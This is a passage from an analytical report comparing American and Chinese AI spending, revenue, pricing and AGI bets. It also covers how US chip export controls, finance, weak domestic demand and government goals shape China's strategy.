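| Models | Private companies compete; regulators approve launches | Private companies compete; the government is a small customer | Poorly |

The two countries differ most in electricity. State Grid, which runs most of China's power network, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan in 2026–2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). One state-owned company can therefore build power lines ahead of demand across most of the country. In the US, a data-centre developer has to work with the utility that serves its site, and that utility needs its state regulator's approval to recover the cost of new lines from customers.

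Both governments now risk public money on chip companies they pick. China does this more and spreads the money across the whole supply chain, but US subsidies are large enough that American chip manufacturing is not a free market.

Data centres are harder to classify because the answer depends on the state telecoms operators. Alibaba and Tencent choose their own projects, raise money at prices set by investors and banks, and their shareholders bear the losses. If Beijing adopts the draft plan to finance 2 trillion yuan of data centres mainly with government bonds and state funds, officials would choose the locations and the public would bear most of the risk. The label would then be much more accurate for data centres than it is now.

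The label is least useful for AI models, the part of the race that gets most of the attention. In both countries, private companies decide what to build and private investors supply most of the money. The Chinese government has more control than the US government over what models may output, and some influence through its shareholdings, but it didn't plan the competition between DeepSeek, Alibaba and their hundreds of rivals.

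## What returns does each side expect?

American developers mostly sell access to the most capable models at high prices. Chinese developers give their models away or charge little for them, and the larger ones hope to recover the cost through cloud computing, advertising and online shopping. Some executives in both countries also want to build AI that matches or surpasses people, which would be worth far more than anything they sell today. Neither country's model developers yet earn enough to justify what the industry is spending.

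### Selling access to the best model

ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's first subscription, cost $20 a month at launch. Zhao explains that people on high American salaries can easily justify that fee if the software saves them time. Likewise, if a programmer costs an employer $100 an hour, a $4 AI task that saves an hour is well worth the price. A rival model might do the job slightly worse for 40 cents, but correcting one mistake could cost more than the $3.60 saved.

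Anthropic wants to go much further than chat and coding. In its share prospectus, the company anticipates millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Customers might then compare its prices with wages, on which most companies spend far more than on software.

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They think coding agents, which became good enough for wide use late in 2025, may have caused the jump. If so, growth could slow once most programmers have them, or pick up again if models learn to do other office work.

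Profits have been less impressive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth.

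OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was about $10.9 billion, by the figures in GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破* (2026), so it spent roughly $2 for every dollar of revenue. 郑 (2026) reported in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期* that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, some $20 billion less than outsiders had expected. In early December the company was still missing its own targets, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

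Developers need a lasting lead to keep prices high. A developer that spent $3 billion training a model and earned $250 million a month from it after running costs would need a year to break even. If a rival released an equally good model after six months at a tenth of the price, the developer might never recover the $3 billion. One assumption behind American AI policy, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), is that the United States can stop rivals from free-riding on its investment in frontier models.

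American developers also rely on a small number of big customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of their business customers, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Huxiu's article on the Rhodium report, which cites the Ramp data. The biggest customers have the most to gain from switching to something cheaper.

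Only a minority of American companies pay for platforms that run open and Chinese models. Among businesses that buy AI through Ramp, the share was 6.1% in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

### Giving the model away

Chinese consumers expect AI to be free. Baidu dropped its subscription for Ernie 4.0 in April 2025, and ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has been free since it launched, according to Zhao. *The Realities of AI Start-Ups in 2025*, a translated article based on interviews with Chinese developers and investors, puts North American consumers' willingness to pay at three to four times that of Chinese consumers. Chinese companies also spend less on software. Zhao calculates that in 2024 the United States spent about $2,284 on software per employed person and China about $84.

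The large Chinese companies therefore try to earn the money in a business they already have. Alibaba gives away Qwen, hoping companies will rent its cloud servers to run it. Huxiu compares this to free samples in a supermarket. Alibaba still has to compete on price and service with other cloud companies that run Qwen. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, matters more to it than its language model because the videos are used directly in advertising and shopping on Douyin.

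Tencent may already be earning a good return this way. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 rose 22% from a year earlier, or about 7.9 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), to 43.6 billion yuan, and it credits AI with making the advertisements more effective and more valuable. If AI caused half of the increase, it was bringing in about $2.3 billion a year, nearly as much as Alibaba earns from all its models. Comparisons of model revenue leave this money out. But outsiders can't check how much AI contributed, since Tencent's advertising revenue would also rise if more merchants sold through WeChat.

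According to 金融界, Jefferies concludes that Chinese cloud companies face less risk than American ones, which have to recover the cost of their chips by selling cloud capacity. This overstates the difference, because Google and Meta can use AI to improve their advertising, as Tencent does. The argument fits Microsoft better.

The Chinese government wants AI to make the rest of the economy more productive. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let factories, logistics networks and robotics companies adopt AI cheaply, which strengthens China's lead in manufacturing. This strategy could succeed for the country even if its technology companies lose money, because the gains don't necessarily go to the companies that paid for the chips. If a free model saves a factory $1 million a year, China is $1 million better off, but Alibaba earns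 nothing unless the factory also rents servers from it.

Chinese developers without a large existing business look for customers abroad. Overseas users have supplied more than half of Moonshot's revenue since late 2025 and supplied 61% of MiniMax's in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. Moonshot is also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of what they earn from services that use its Kimi K3 model. Anyone can download K3, but most companies would need a large cloud provider to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Under the terms Moonshot wants, the American cloud companies would keep at least 70% of the revenue from those services.

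Chinese developers are also testing whether customers at home will pay more. Most of them raised prices in 2026, and in August DeepSeek began charging extra at busy times. When ByteDance tried Doubao subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan (about $10, $30 and $75) in May, many users' first reaction was to worry that the free version would get worse.

### Revenue, prices and use

Using figures from March to August 2026, Rhodium Group estimates that seven large Chinese developers had combined annual recurring revenue (ARR) of about $10.7 billion. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026) lists the seven as ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Kuaishou, a short-video company. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about ten times as much.

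| Company | ARR | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | about 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 39% (first quarter) |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Zhipu | $1.6–1.8 billion | 26% (first half) |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | – |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% (first half) |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | about 45% (July) |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI developer is mostly computing power. For Zhipu, 凤凰网 gives $1.6 billion, while China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives $1.8 billion.

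Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, as You and Bye explain. The Chinese total leaves out Tencent and Baidu, but they would have to add tens of billions of dollars to change the overall comparison.

Price explains much of the gap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis estimates that a standard task costs $2–4 on the best Claude models and $1–2 on the most expensive GPT models. According to Huxiu, most leading Chinese models cost $0.04–0.50 per task, and the best few cost $0.50–1. List prices can make the difference look larger. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, 89 times as much. Price per task is a fairer comparison because Flash is a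 small, fast model, Opus is a large one, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish a job.

A company can charge low prices without selling at a loss. DeepSeek reportedly makes a gross margin of 83% on selling access to its models for other companies' software, about the same as Anthropic. Its company-wide margin is much lower, probably because it also pays to run a free chatbot. Zhipu and MiniMax had lower margins of 41% and 25% in 2025, and both have fallen this year.

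Chinese models process a very large number of tokens for the revenue they bring in. China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day across the country in March 2026, up from 100 billion a day in early 2024. By June, ByteDance's Doubao models alone were processing more than 180 trillion a day. If all of ByteDance's $4 billion of ARR came from those tokens, it would earn about six US cents per million. Many of the tokens earn nothing directly because they are used in the free chatbot and ByteDance's own apps.

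ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users but takes in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to figures in Huxiu. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. Douyin earns an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertising to 750–800 million users, or about 1.3 yuan each. A small improvement to Douyin's advertising is therefore worth more to ByteDance than doubling the chatbot's revenue.

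Data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, support the same conclusion. By June 2026 its customers were sending Chinese models about 18 trillion tokens a week and American models about 5.5 trillion. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the world market because, as Sinolytics notes, it attracts a disproportionate number of independent developers, who care more about price than a bank or hospital might.

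### How much revenue would repay the spending?

Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return each year. For every $100 spent, a company must then get back about $26.40 a year, or $132 over the five years.

The four biggest American spenders plan about $730 billion of capex in 2026. The cash they need each year is

$730 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $193 billion.

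If half of their revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs, they need about $385 billion in revenue a year. The same assumptions give much smaller sums for Rhodium's Chinese total.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, 2026 | $730 billion | $139 billion |
| Cash needed each year for five years | $193 billion | $37 billion |
| Revenue needed each year at a 50% cash margin | $385 billion | $73 billion |
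| Annualised model revenue, mid-2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.7 billion (seven developers) |

American model revenue is a little over a quarter of what the calculation requires, and Chinese revenue is about a seventh. Rhodium makes a simpler comparison, reported by Stan, in which Chinese developers' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's Chinese capex. On the same basis, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue covers about 13% of Rhodium's $800 billion American total. China's revenue is therefore a tenth of America's, but the gap is less than twofold relative to spending.

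Growth could soon close the American gap. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would pass $385 billion in a little under two years. At that pace, Chinese revenue would take almost three years to reach $73 billion. Some Chinese developers are growing much faster. Zhipu's ARR rose from $74 million in January to about $1.6 billion in August. But Morgan Stanley expects consumer AI in China to bring in only about $44 billion a year by 2030, according to 凤凰网, so businesses would have to supply much of the rest.

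The calculation leaves out several kinds of income. OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of the market. You and Bye cite an estimate that the worldwide generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, about half of what the American companies need. Cloud companies also rent servers for databases, websites and other ordinary work. Tencent's extra advertising income would count as a return too, as would any similar gain at Meta.

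It also assumes that buildings wear out as fast as chips. If 35% of the money went on buildings, roughly as at Google, and those buildings lasted 20 years, the American companies would need about $310 billion of revenue a year instead of $385 billion.

Some of the omissions make the required revenue look too low. The calculation covers only one year's capex, but the companies expect to keep investing. If they spent another $730 billion in 2027, they would need about $770 billion of revenue a year while both sets of equipment were in use. The 50% margin may also be too high for Chinese companies, given their prices. At a 25% margin, the Chinese companies would need about $147 billion a year instead of $73 billion.

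OpenAI must also pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. This reduces the developers' profits but doesn't change the industry's overall payback, because the money goes to companies that paid for the data centres.

### Betting on AGI

Global Neighbours argues that many investors are already betting on a few eventual winners rather than on today's profits. A company that built AGI first might win a far larger prize.

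A second example shows why reasonable people could disagree about whether to chase the prize. Suppose spending an extra $500 billion, a little less than the gap between American and Chinese capex this year, buys a chance at $10 trillion. The bet breaks even if the chance is 5%, because 5% of $10 trillion is $500 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 8% expects to gain $300 billion on average, and someone who puts it at 2% expects to lose $300 billion. Their estimates differ by six percentage points, which is enough to justify opposite strategies, and nobody can estimate the chance of something this new that precisely.

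The case for extra spending depends on how much it improves the odds of building AGI first, as well as on whether AGI is possible. An optimist might think there is a 50% chance that anyone can build AGI soon and that, if so, the extra spending raises the spender's chance of getting there first by 20 percentage points. The spending then improves the overall odds by 10 points, so the optimist invests. A sceptic might put the figures at 20% and 10 points, for an overall gain of 2 points. The sceptic could believe AGI is possible and still refuse the bet, for instance because rivals would catch up quickly.

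The prize may also arrive later or be smaller than expected. If it arrives in ten years and investors want 10% a year, $10 trillion is worth about $3.9 trillion today, and the chance of winning needed to break even rises to 13%. If competition passes nine-tenths of the benefit to customers, the spender keeps $1 trillion and needs a 50% chance of winning to break even, even with no delay. A government might still pay, because it cares about its citizens' gains as well as one company's profits.

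American executives talk about AGI more than Chinese officials do, but they also care about ordinary sales. Amodei, who expects something like AGI very soon, told Fortune in late 2025, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026). His company, Anthropic, has since signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. That spending is compatible with his focus on revenue if Anthropic thinks its current customers will pay for the research that leads to AGI.

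Several prominent Americans question their country's priorities in AI. Gray and Gary cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu, who argue that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare, want the United States to focus more on practical applications. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the country is "racing toward the wrong finish line". Gray and Gary themselves worry that American growth has come to depend on expensive chips, huge data centres and the assumption that models will keep improving as they get bigger.

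DeepSeek's Liang wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has gone further. At his company's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But the investment plan Alibaba announced in February 2025 was for 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, only about as much as Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026. Baidu's Robin Li has stayed closer to the official emphasis, saying in May 2026 that agents and applications would matter most in the next stage of AI.

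Executives' statements about superintelligence are weak evidence of what they believe, because ambitious goals help them attract researchers and investors. Their companies' decisions are better evidence. A company that expected a short lead in AGI to become permanent would have a strong reason to keep its best model secret, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba have published powerful models. They may expect rivals to catch up anyway, or may need the customers and reputation that open models bring.

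Investors in Chinese developers also seem to be betting on the distant future. Rhodium calculated valuation-to-ARR ratios of 21 for Anthropic, 50 for Moonshot and 163 for DeepSeek, according to 凤凰网. Its ratio for OpenAI is 34, although OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion is only about 21 times its August ARR. Investors who value DeepSeek at 163 times its ARR can't be counting on this year's sales of cheap AI to earn their money back.

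## Why did the two strategies diverge?

Chinese companies may spend less on AI than American ones because they can't get enough chips, can't raise enough money or can't charge their customers enough. They may also be following a government with different aims, or doubt that AGI is close enough to justify unlimited spending. These causes are hard to separate because one can lead to another. For example, a developer with too few chips builds a weaker model, earns less from it and then struggles to attract investors.

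Chinese companies also have much smaller sales. Even if they invested as large a share of their sales as American companies, the United States would still outspend China by about 4.5 to 1 this year. Shortages and caution may explain why Chinese companies invest a smaller share of their sales, but they do less to explain why those sales are so much smaller.

### A shortage of chips

If a shortage of chips limits Chinese companies' spending, they should spend less than planned when Washington tightens its export controls, even if they have plenty of cash, and more when supply improves. Washington has tightened and relaxed the controls several times, so this prediction can be tested.

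The October 2022 export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, a slower chip that complied with the rules, which DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*), and the H800 needed a licence too. From November 2023 Chinese companies also needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their subsidiaries abroad. Later changes left some doubt about this requirement, so the Bureau confirmed it in May 2026 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

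The Bureau announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the requirement. It also warned companies in that announcement that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

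US policy on selling chips to China also changed direction. In 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. From 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the much more powerful H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, submit the chips to independent testing and take precautions against misuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments began in August, Rhodium Group reports.

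Chinese companies could also rent the best American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the limit, far fewer than a large training run needs.

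The November rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). The rule followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

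### What happened to Tencent's spending

Tencent had plenty of money in 2025 but still spent less than it had planned. In March, it planned to spend a low-teens percentage of its revenue on capex (Fortune, 2025). It spent 79.2 billion yuan, just over 10% of revenue, whereas 12% would have been about 91 billion. The company's president, Martin Lau, said it missed its internal plans because it couldn't get enough advanced chips (Mo and Kim, Reuters, 2026).

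Tencent's capex rose 3% over 2025 as a whole, but it trended downwards during the year after a short rise at the end of 2024, according to Rhodium. By the third quarter it was only about 13 billion yuan. Tencent had the cash to invest more, as its free cash flow for the year was 182.6 billion yuan, more than twice its capex, according to the company's release in Utusan's *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026).

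Supply improved in 2026 as SMIC made more chips and the H200 became easier to get. Tencent's capex rose to 59 billion yuan in the second quarter and 81.4 billion in the third, more than it had spent in all of 2025. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, spent about 32 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, when Tencent spent 13 billion.

Tencent also had more use for chips in 2026 because it was hiring researchers to build a stronger model of its own. Some of the extra money may have bought no extra computing power, since Lau says equipment prices are unusually high (Yicai Global, *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). But a company with so much cash had little other reason to miss its own spending plan in 2025.

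The November rule is now providing a second test. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that budget. With enough Chinese chips, the companies could keep their total spending the same, but domestic factories can't keep up with demand, and three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

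One source expects Tencent's spending to fall next year, while Tencent's managers told investors that it would stay near this year's peak. The managers may not want to alarm shareholders, or the source may be describing a budget that Tencent hasn't settled. The companies are still waiting to see how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

Chip shortages also give Chinese companies good reason to put more effort into AI applications, because they slow the development of new models. Tencent expects Chinese chips to handle inference for its small, efficient models, but Tencent president Martin Lau says its next Hunyuan model will take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Zhipu has already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing access to computing power abroad could stretch the time between its major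 releases from six months to more than a year.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu is more optimistic. He says his company's own chips can already support the training of very large models, but he does not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong, so he has a reason to praise its products.

Chip scarcity is the best explanation for Tencent's low spending in 2025, and probably for some of the caution elsewhere in China. It explains less of the total gap between Chinese and American spending. Rhodium expects Chinese capex to grow 103% in 2026, after 33% in 2025, but American companies are still spending about six times as much. Chinese companies might have bought more chips if Washington had lifted its export controls completely, but they would have needed the money to pay for them.

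### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Critics of the controls argue that they changed China's strategy instead of simply slowing the country down. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on policy documents, model releases, research papers, patents and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It examines how often programmers "forked" language-model projects (made copies to modify) around major American policy decisions.

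For every 1,000 projects, those associated with China gained an average of 143 extra forks (copies) a week, and those associated with the United States gained 12. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to chips. After the 2022 rules, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power, such as model compression and more efficient inference.

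A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to train models more efficiently, so that it can build larger ones with the chips it has. It also gives the developer a reason to publish a model's weights, because cloud companies and customers can then supply the computing power to run it. A developer with plenty of chips could instead charge for access and keep all the revenue.

The study finds an association, and other factors may explain part of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and that release would have drawn Chinese programmers to language models even without the controls. China's "Internet Plus" strategy was already encouraging open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and the United States also had policies that supported open-source AI.

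DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives mixed support to the theory. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, he said that DeepSeek had always intended to publish its models, while Zhipu seemed to do so under pressure from competitors. He also said that greater efficiency lets DeepSeek train larger models with limited computing power. His comments appear in ifeng's selection of quotations, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) noted that DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic.

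US export controls on chips probably explain China's interest in efficiency better than its interest in openness. Any developer short of chips has to economise, but it can still keep its model private. The controls may also have made open models more attractive to Chinese users, who can run a downloaded model without worrying that an American company will cut off their access.

### A shortage of money

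If Chinese companies were short of money, they would leave available chips unbought, and start-ups would struggle more than companies with large profits. Spending would also rise and fall with investors' confidence.

Liang's remark that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models seems to support this explanation, but he made the point in terms of chips. He estimated that the largest models use about 800 billion of their parameters at a time, while Chinese models use tens of billions. Training a model of the larger size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek then had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

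Liang spoke before DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June and $15.9 billion in October. If each GB300 costs $60,000, including its share of servers and networking, 50,000 would cost $3 billion. DeepSeek could now buy several times that many if exporters were allowed to sell them, but Washington's January rule opened the way for the H200, an older chip. Liang told investors that he would ideally spend the money within six months because Nvidia chips were worth more to him than cash in a bank. Money was a serious obstacle for DeepSeek in May, but access to chips may be the main one now.

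Chinese AI start-ups still have access to only about a tenth of the money that American ones have, according to Yap's *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). That is about three times what Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised in the first eight months of 2026.

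An essay in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, suggests that the American stock boom raises AI spending that would otherwise be too low. Many people benefit from AI without paying the company that built it, so companies invest less than would be best for society. For example, a $100 million data centre might earn its owner $90 million and save other businesses $40 million. The owner would lose $10 million by building it, although the economy would gain $30 million. Optimistic investors may fund the data centre anyway because they overestimate what the owner will earn.

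The Caixin essay cites as evidence that American investors now demand almost no extra return for holding shares instead of safe bonds. AI capital spending accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, but it added only a fraction of a percentage point to growth in China. The essay recommends that Beijing use state funds and bank lending to make up for China's quieter stock market. This would help the economy only if the extra data centres were useful enough to justify their cost. If the data centre in the example saved other businesses only $5 million, the economy would lose $5 million by building it.

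Tencent and ByteDance can borrow cheaply, but Chinese start-ups lack investors willing to buy shares in companies that may lose money for years.

Finance matters more now that chips have started to arrive and Tencent's free cash flow has turned negative. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, compared China's AI companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Stan.

Logan Wright of Rhodium expects finance to prove more decisive than chips in the long run. That is plausible for start-ups, which need new investors every year or two, but less convincing for the large internet companies, which have large cash reserves. Investors' willingness to invest also depends partly on chips, since a developer that can't get them will probably have less to sell. If money were the main cause, Chinese spending should have held up after the November rule, because the rule did not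 immediately reduce Alibaba's or Tencent's cash.

### Customers who pay little

If low prices at home hold Chinese companies back, more chips or capital would not be enough. The companies would look for customers abroad and use AI to improve other businesses, as many of them do.

Low wages are one reason Chinese customers pay little for AI. Companies have less reason to replace people with AI where labour is cheap, according to the Caixin essay. Suppose AI can save an hour of work for $4, and checking its output costs another $7. An American company that pays $50 for the hour would save $39 by using AI, while a Chinese company that pays $10 would spend $1 more than it would on the worker.

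Weak demand may also explain much of the difference in company size. By Ganglani's figures, Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue was $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of the revenue of Amazon's cloud division. Alibaba's total capex was $7.5 billion, about a seventh of what Amazon spent on its cloud division alone. Alibaba spends less largely because its cloud business is much smaller. Some of the difference in cloud size comes from Amazon's customers abroad. China Money Network's *China's AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) notes that American companies benefit from their global reach and well-known brands.

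Customers' reluctance to pay only partly explains the low prices of Chinese models. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could earn more by charging more, because halving its prices would barely increase use. It sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he considers a reasonable profit. Moonshot and MiniMax earn more than half their revenue abroad, yet Chinese models are usually still much cheaper than American ones. Competition between hundreds of developers probably keeps prices down too, as do open weights, which let other companies sell the same model.

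Weak demand at home is a good explanation for why Chinese companies earn money through advertising, shopping and cloud services. It probably also explains much of the spending gap, because it limits the revenue companies can reinvest. A shortage of chips can't explain why Chinese employers spent so little on software before the export controls began.

### What the two governments want

The Chinese government's goals may have shaped the country's strategy before the chip shortage did. If so, official plans from before October 2022 would already have emphasised self-reliance and industry, and Beijing would discourage companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed it.

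China's 2017 State Council plan promoted AI across the economy, and the Five-Year Plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 made technological self-reliance a national priority, according to Jin and colleagues. In its analysis of US export controls, Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to build its own industry. This helps explain why the state spends so much on chip factories and relatively little on model developers. Rhodium expects that even if Beijing increased its support, most of the extra money would go to chips.

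China also has a large manufacturing industry that could use AI. In Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the Chinese firm Yuekai Securities, argues that factories make China a better place than the United States to test and deploy AI on a large scale. He says that private investors in the United States focus on revenue and valuations, while China builds AI into state economic plans.

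Analysts at China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a state-backed investment bank, argue that state and private investors also expect different returns, wait for different lengths of time and favour different industries (The Star, *China wants chips, US needs power*). A government might accept a low return on a chip factory that makes the country more independent, but Google's shareholders have little reason to do so.

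Chinese companies don't always share the government's priorities. They bought far more Nvidia chips than Huawei chips in 2024, and Tencent had planned to keep buying Nvidia's in 2027. The government chose self-reliance, but for Tencent it is a constraint that both Beijing and Washington impose.

Government aims are a good explanation of where Chinese public money goes and why officials emphasise industrial uses. They explain the size of the spending gap less well, because companies pay for most AI spending in both countries. Washington relies on private companies to decide how much to build, so American spending can rise quickly when investors are optimistic. But the US government has strongly influenced how much Chinese companies can build by deciding which chips those companies can buy or rent.

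### Different beliefs about AGI

If American confidence in AGI caused the two strategies to diverge, Chinese companies that share that confidence should behave like American ones when they have the money and chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in AGI. He described the next steps as AI that can keep learning, then AI that can develop its own successors, and then robots that can work in the physical world. He called consumer and business products by-products of pursuing AGI. Despite this belief, DeepSeek has not followed an American-style strategy. It has trained much smaller models than the American leaders because it had fewer chips and less money.

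He also seems to think AGI will be less decisive than many Americans believe. He expects self-improving AI to arrive gradually, and he told investors that no company could keep the benefits of AI to itself. He plans to publish even DeepSeek's strongest model. People who agree that AGI is possible can still disagree about whether to keep it secret or spend heavily to build it first.

American beliefs about AGI have affected China's strategy through the export controls. Rhodium describes a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in computing power. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, instead sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI's development and thinks tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to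 replace American chips. The November rule is closer to what Anthropic wanted, so American expectations about AGI have probably contributed to the Chinese chip shortage.

Beliefs about competition may also matter, apart from AGI. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, argues that finishing third would cost far more than overinvesting, according to The Star. The investor Michael Burry thinks faith and fear of missing out are driving the boom. Either motive would encourage companies to spend ahead of their revenue.

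Expectations about AGI explain American investment better than Chinese investment. They help explain why US investors support companies with large losses and enormous spending commitments. But Amazon could justify much of its spending by pointing to customers who want more cloud capacity, even if its managers thought AGI was decades away. Chinese companies may spend less because they are more sceptical about AGI, but a company that can't buy enough chips would spend less whatever it believed.

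### America is short of power and China is short of chips

China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States, according to Luo, but has only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75%. American companies can buy the best chips but often wait years to connect to the power grid. Chinese companies can usually get power and buildings more quickly, but not the best chips. CICC's analysts think these different shortages help explain why China has concentrated on developing chips and the United States on building data centres and power plants.

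The shortages also affect which chips companies use. An American company with limited electricity has good reason to fill its data centre with the newest chips, which do more work with the same power, while a Chinese company with plenty of power but few good chips has good reason to keep older ones running. This may also help explain why the American lead is much bigger in money than in data-centre capacity.

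Abundant electricity doesn't fully make up for weaker chips. Liang estimated that four Huawei 950 chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, and that a Huawei system costs somewhat more than its Nvidia equivalent. He would expect to use Nvidia chips for five years but Huawei chips for at most three, because after that they would consume too much power. If two equivalent systems each cost $100 million, the Nvidia one would cost $20 million a year over its life and the Huawei one at least $33 million, before electricity.

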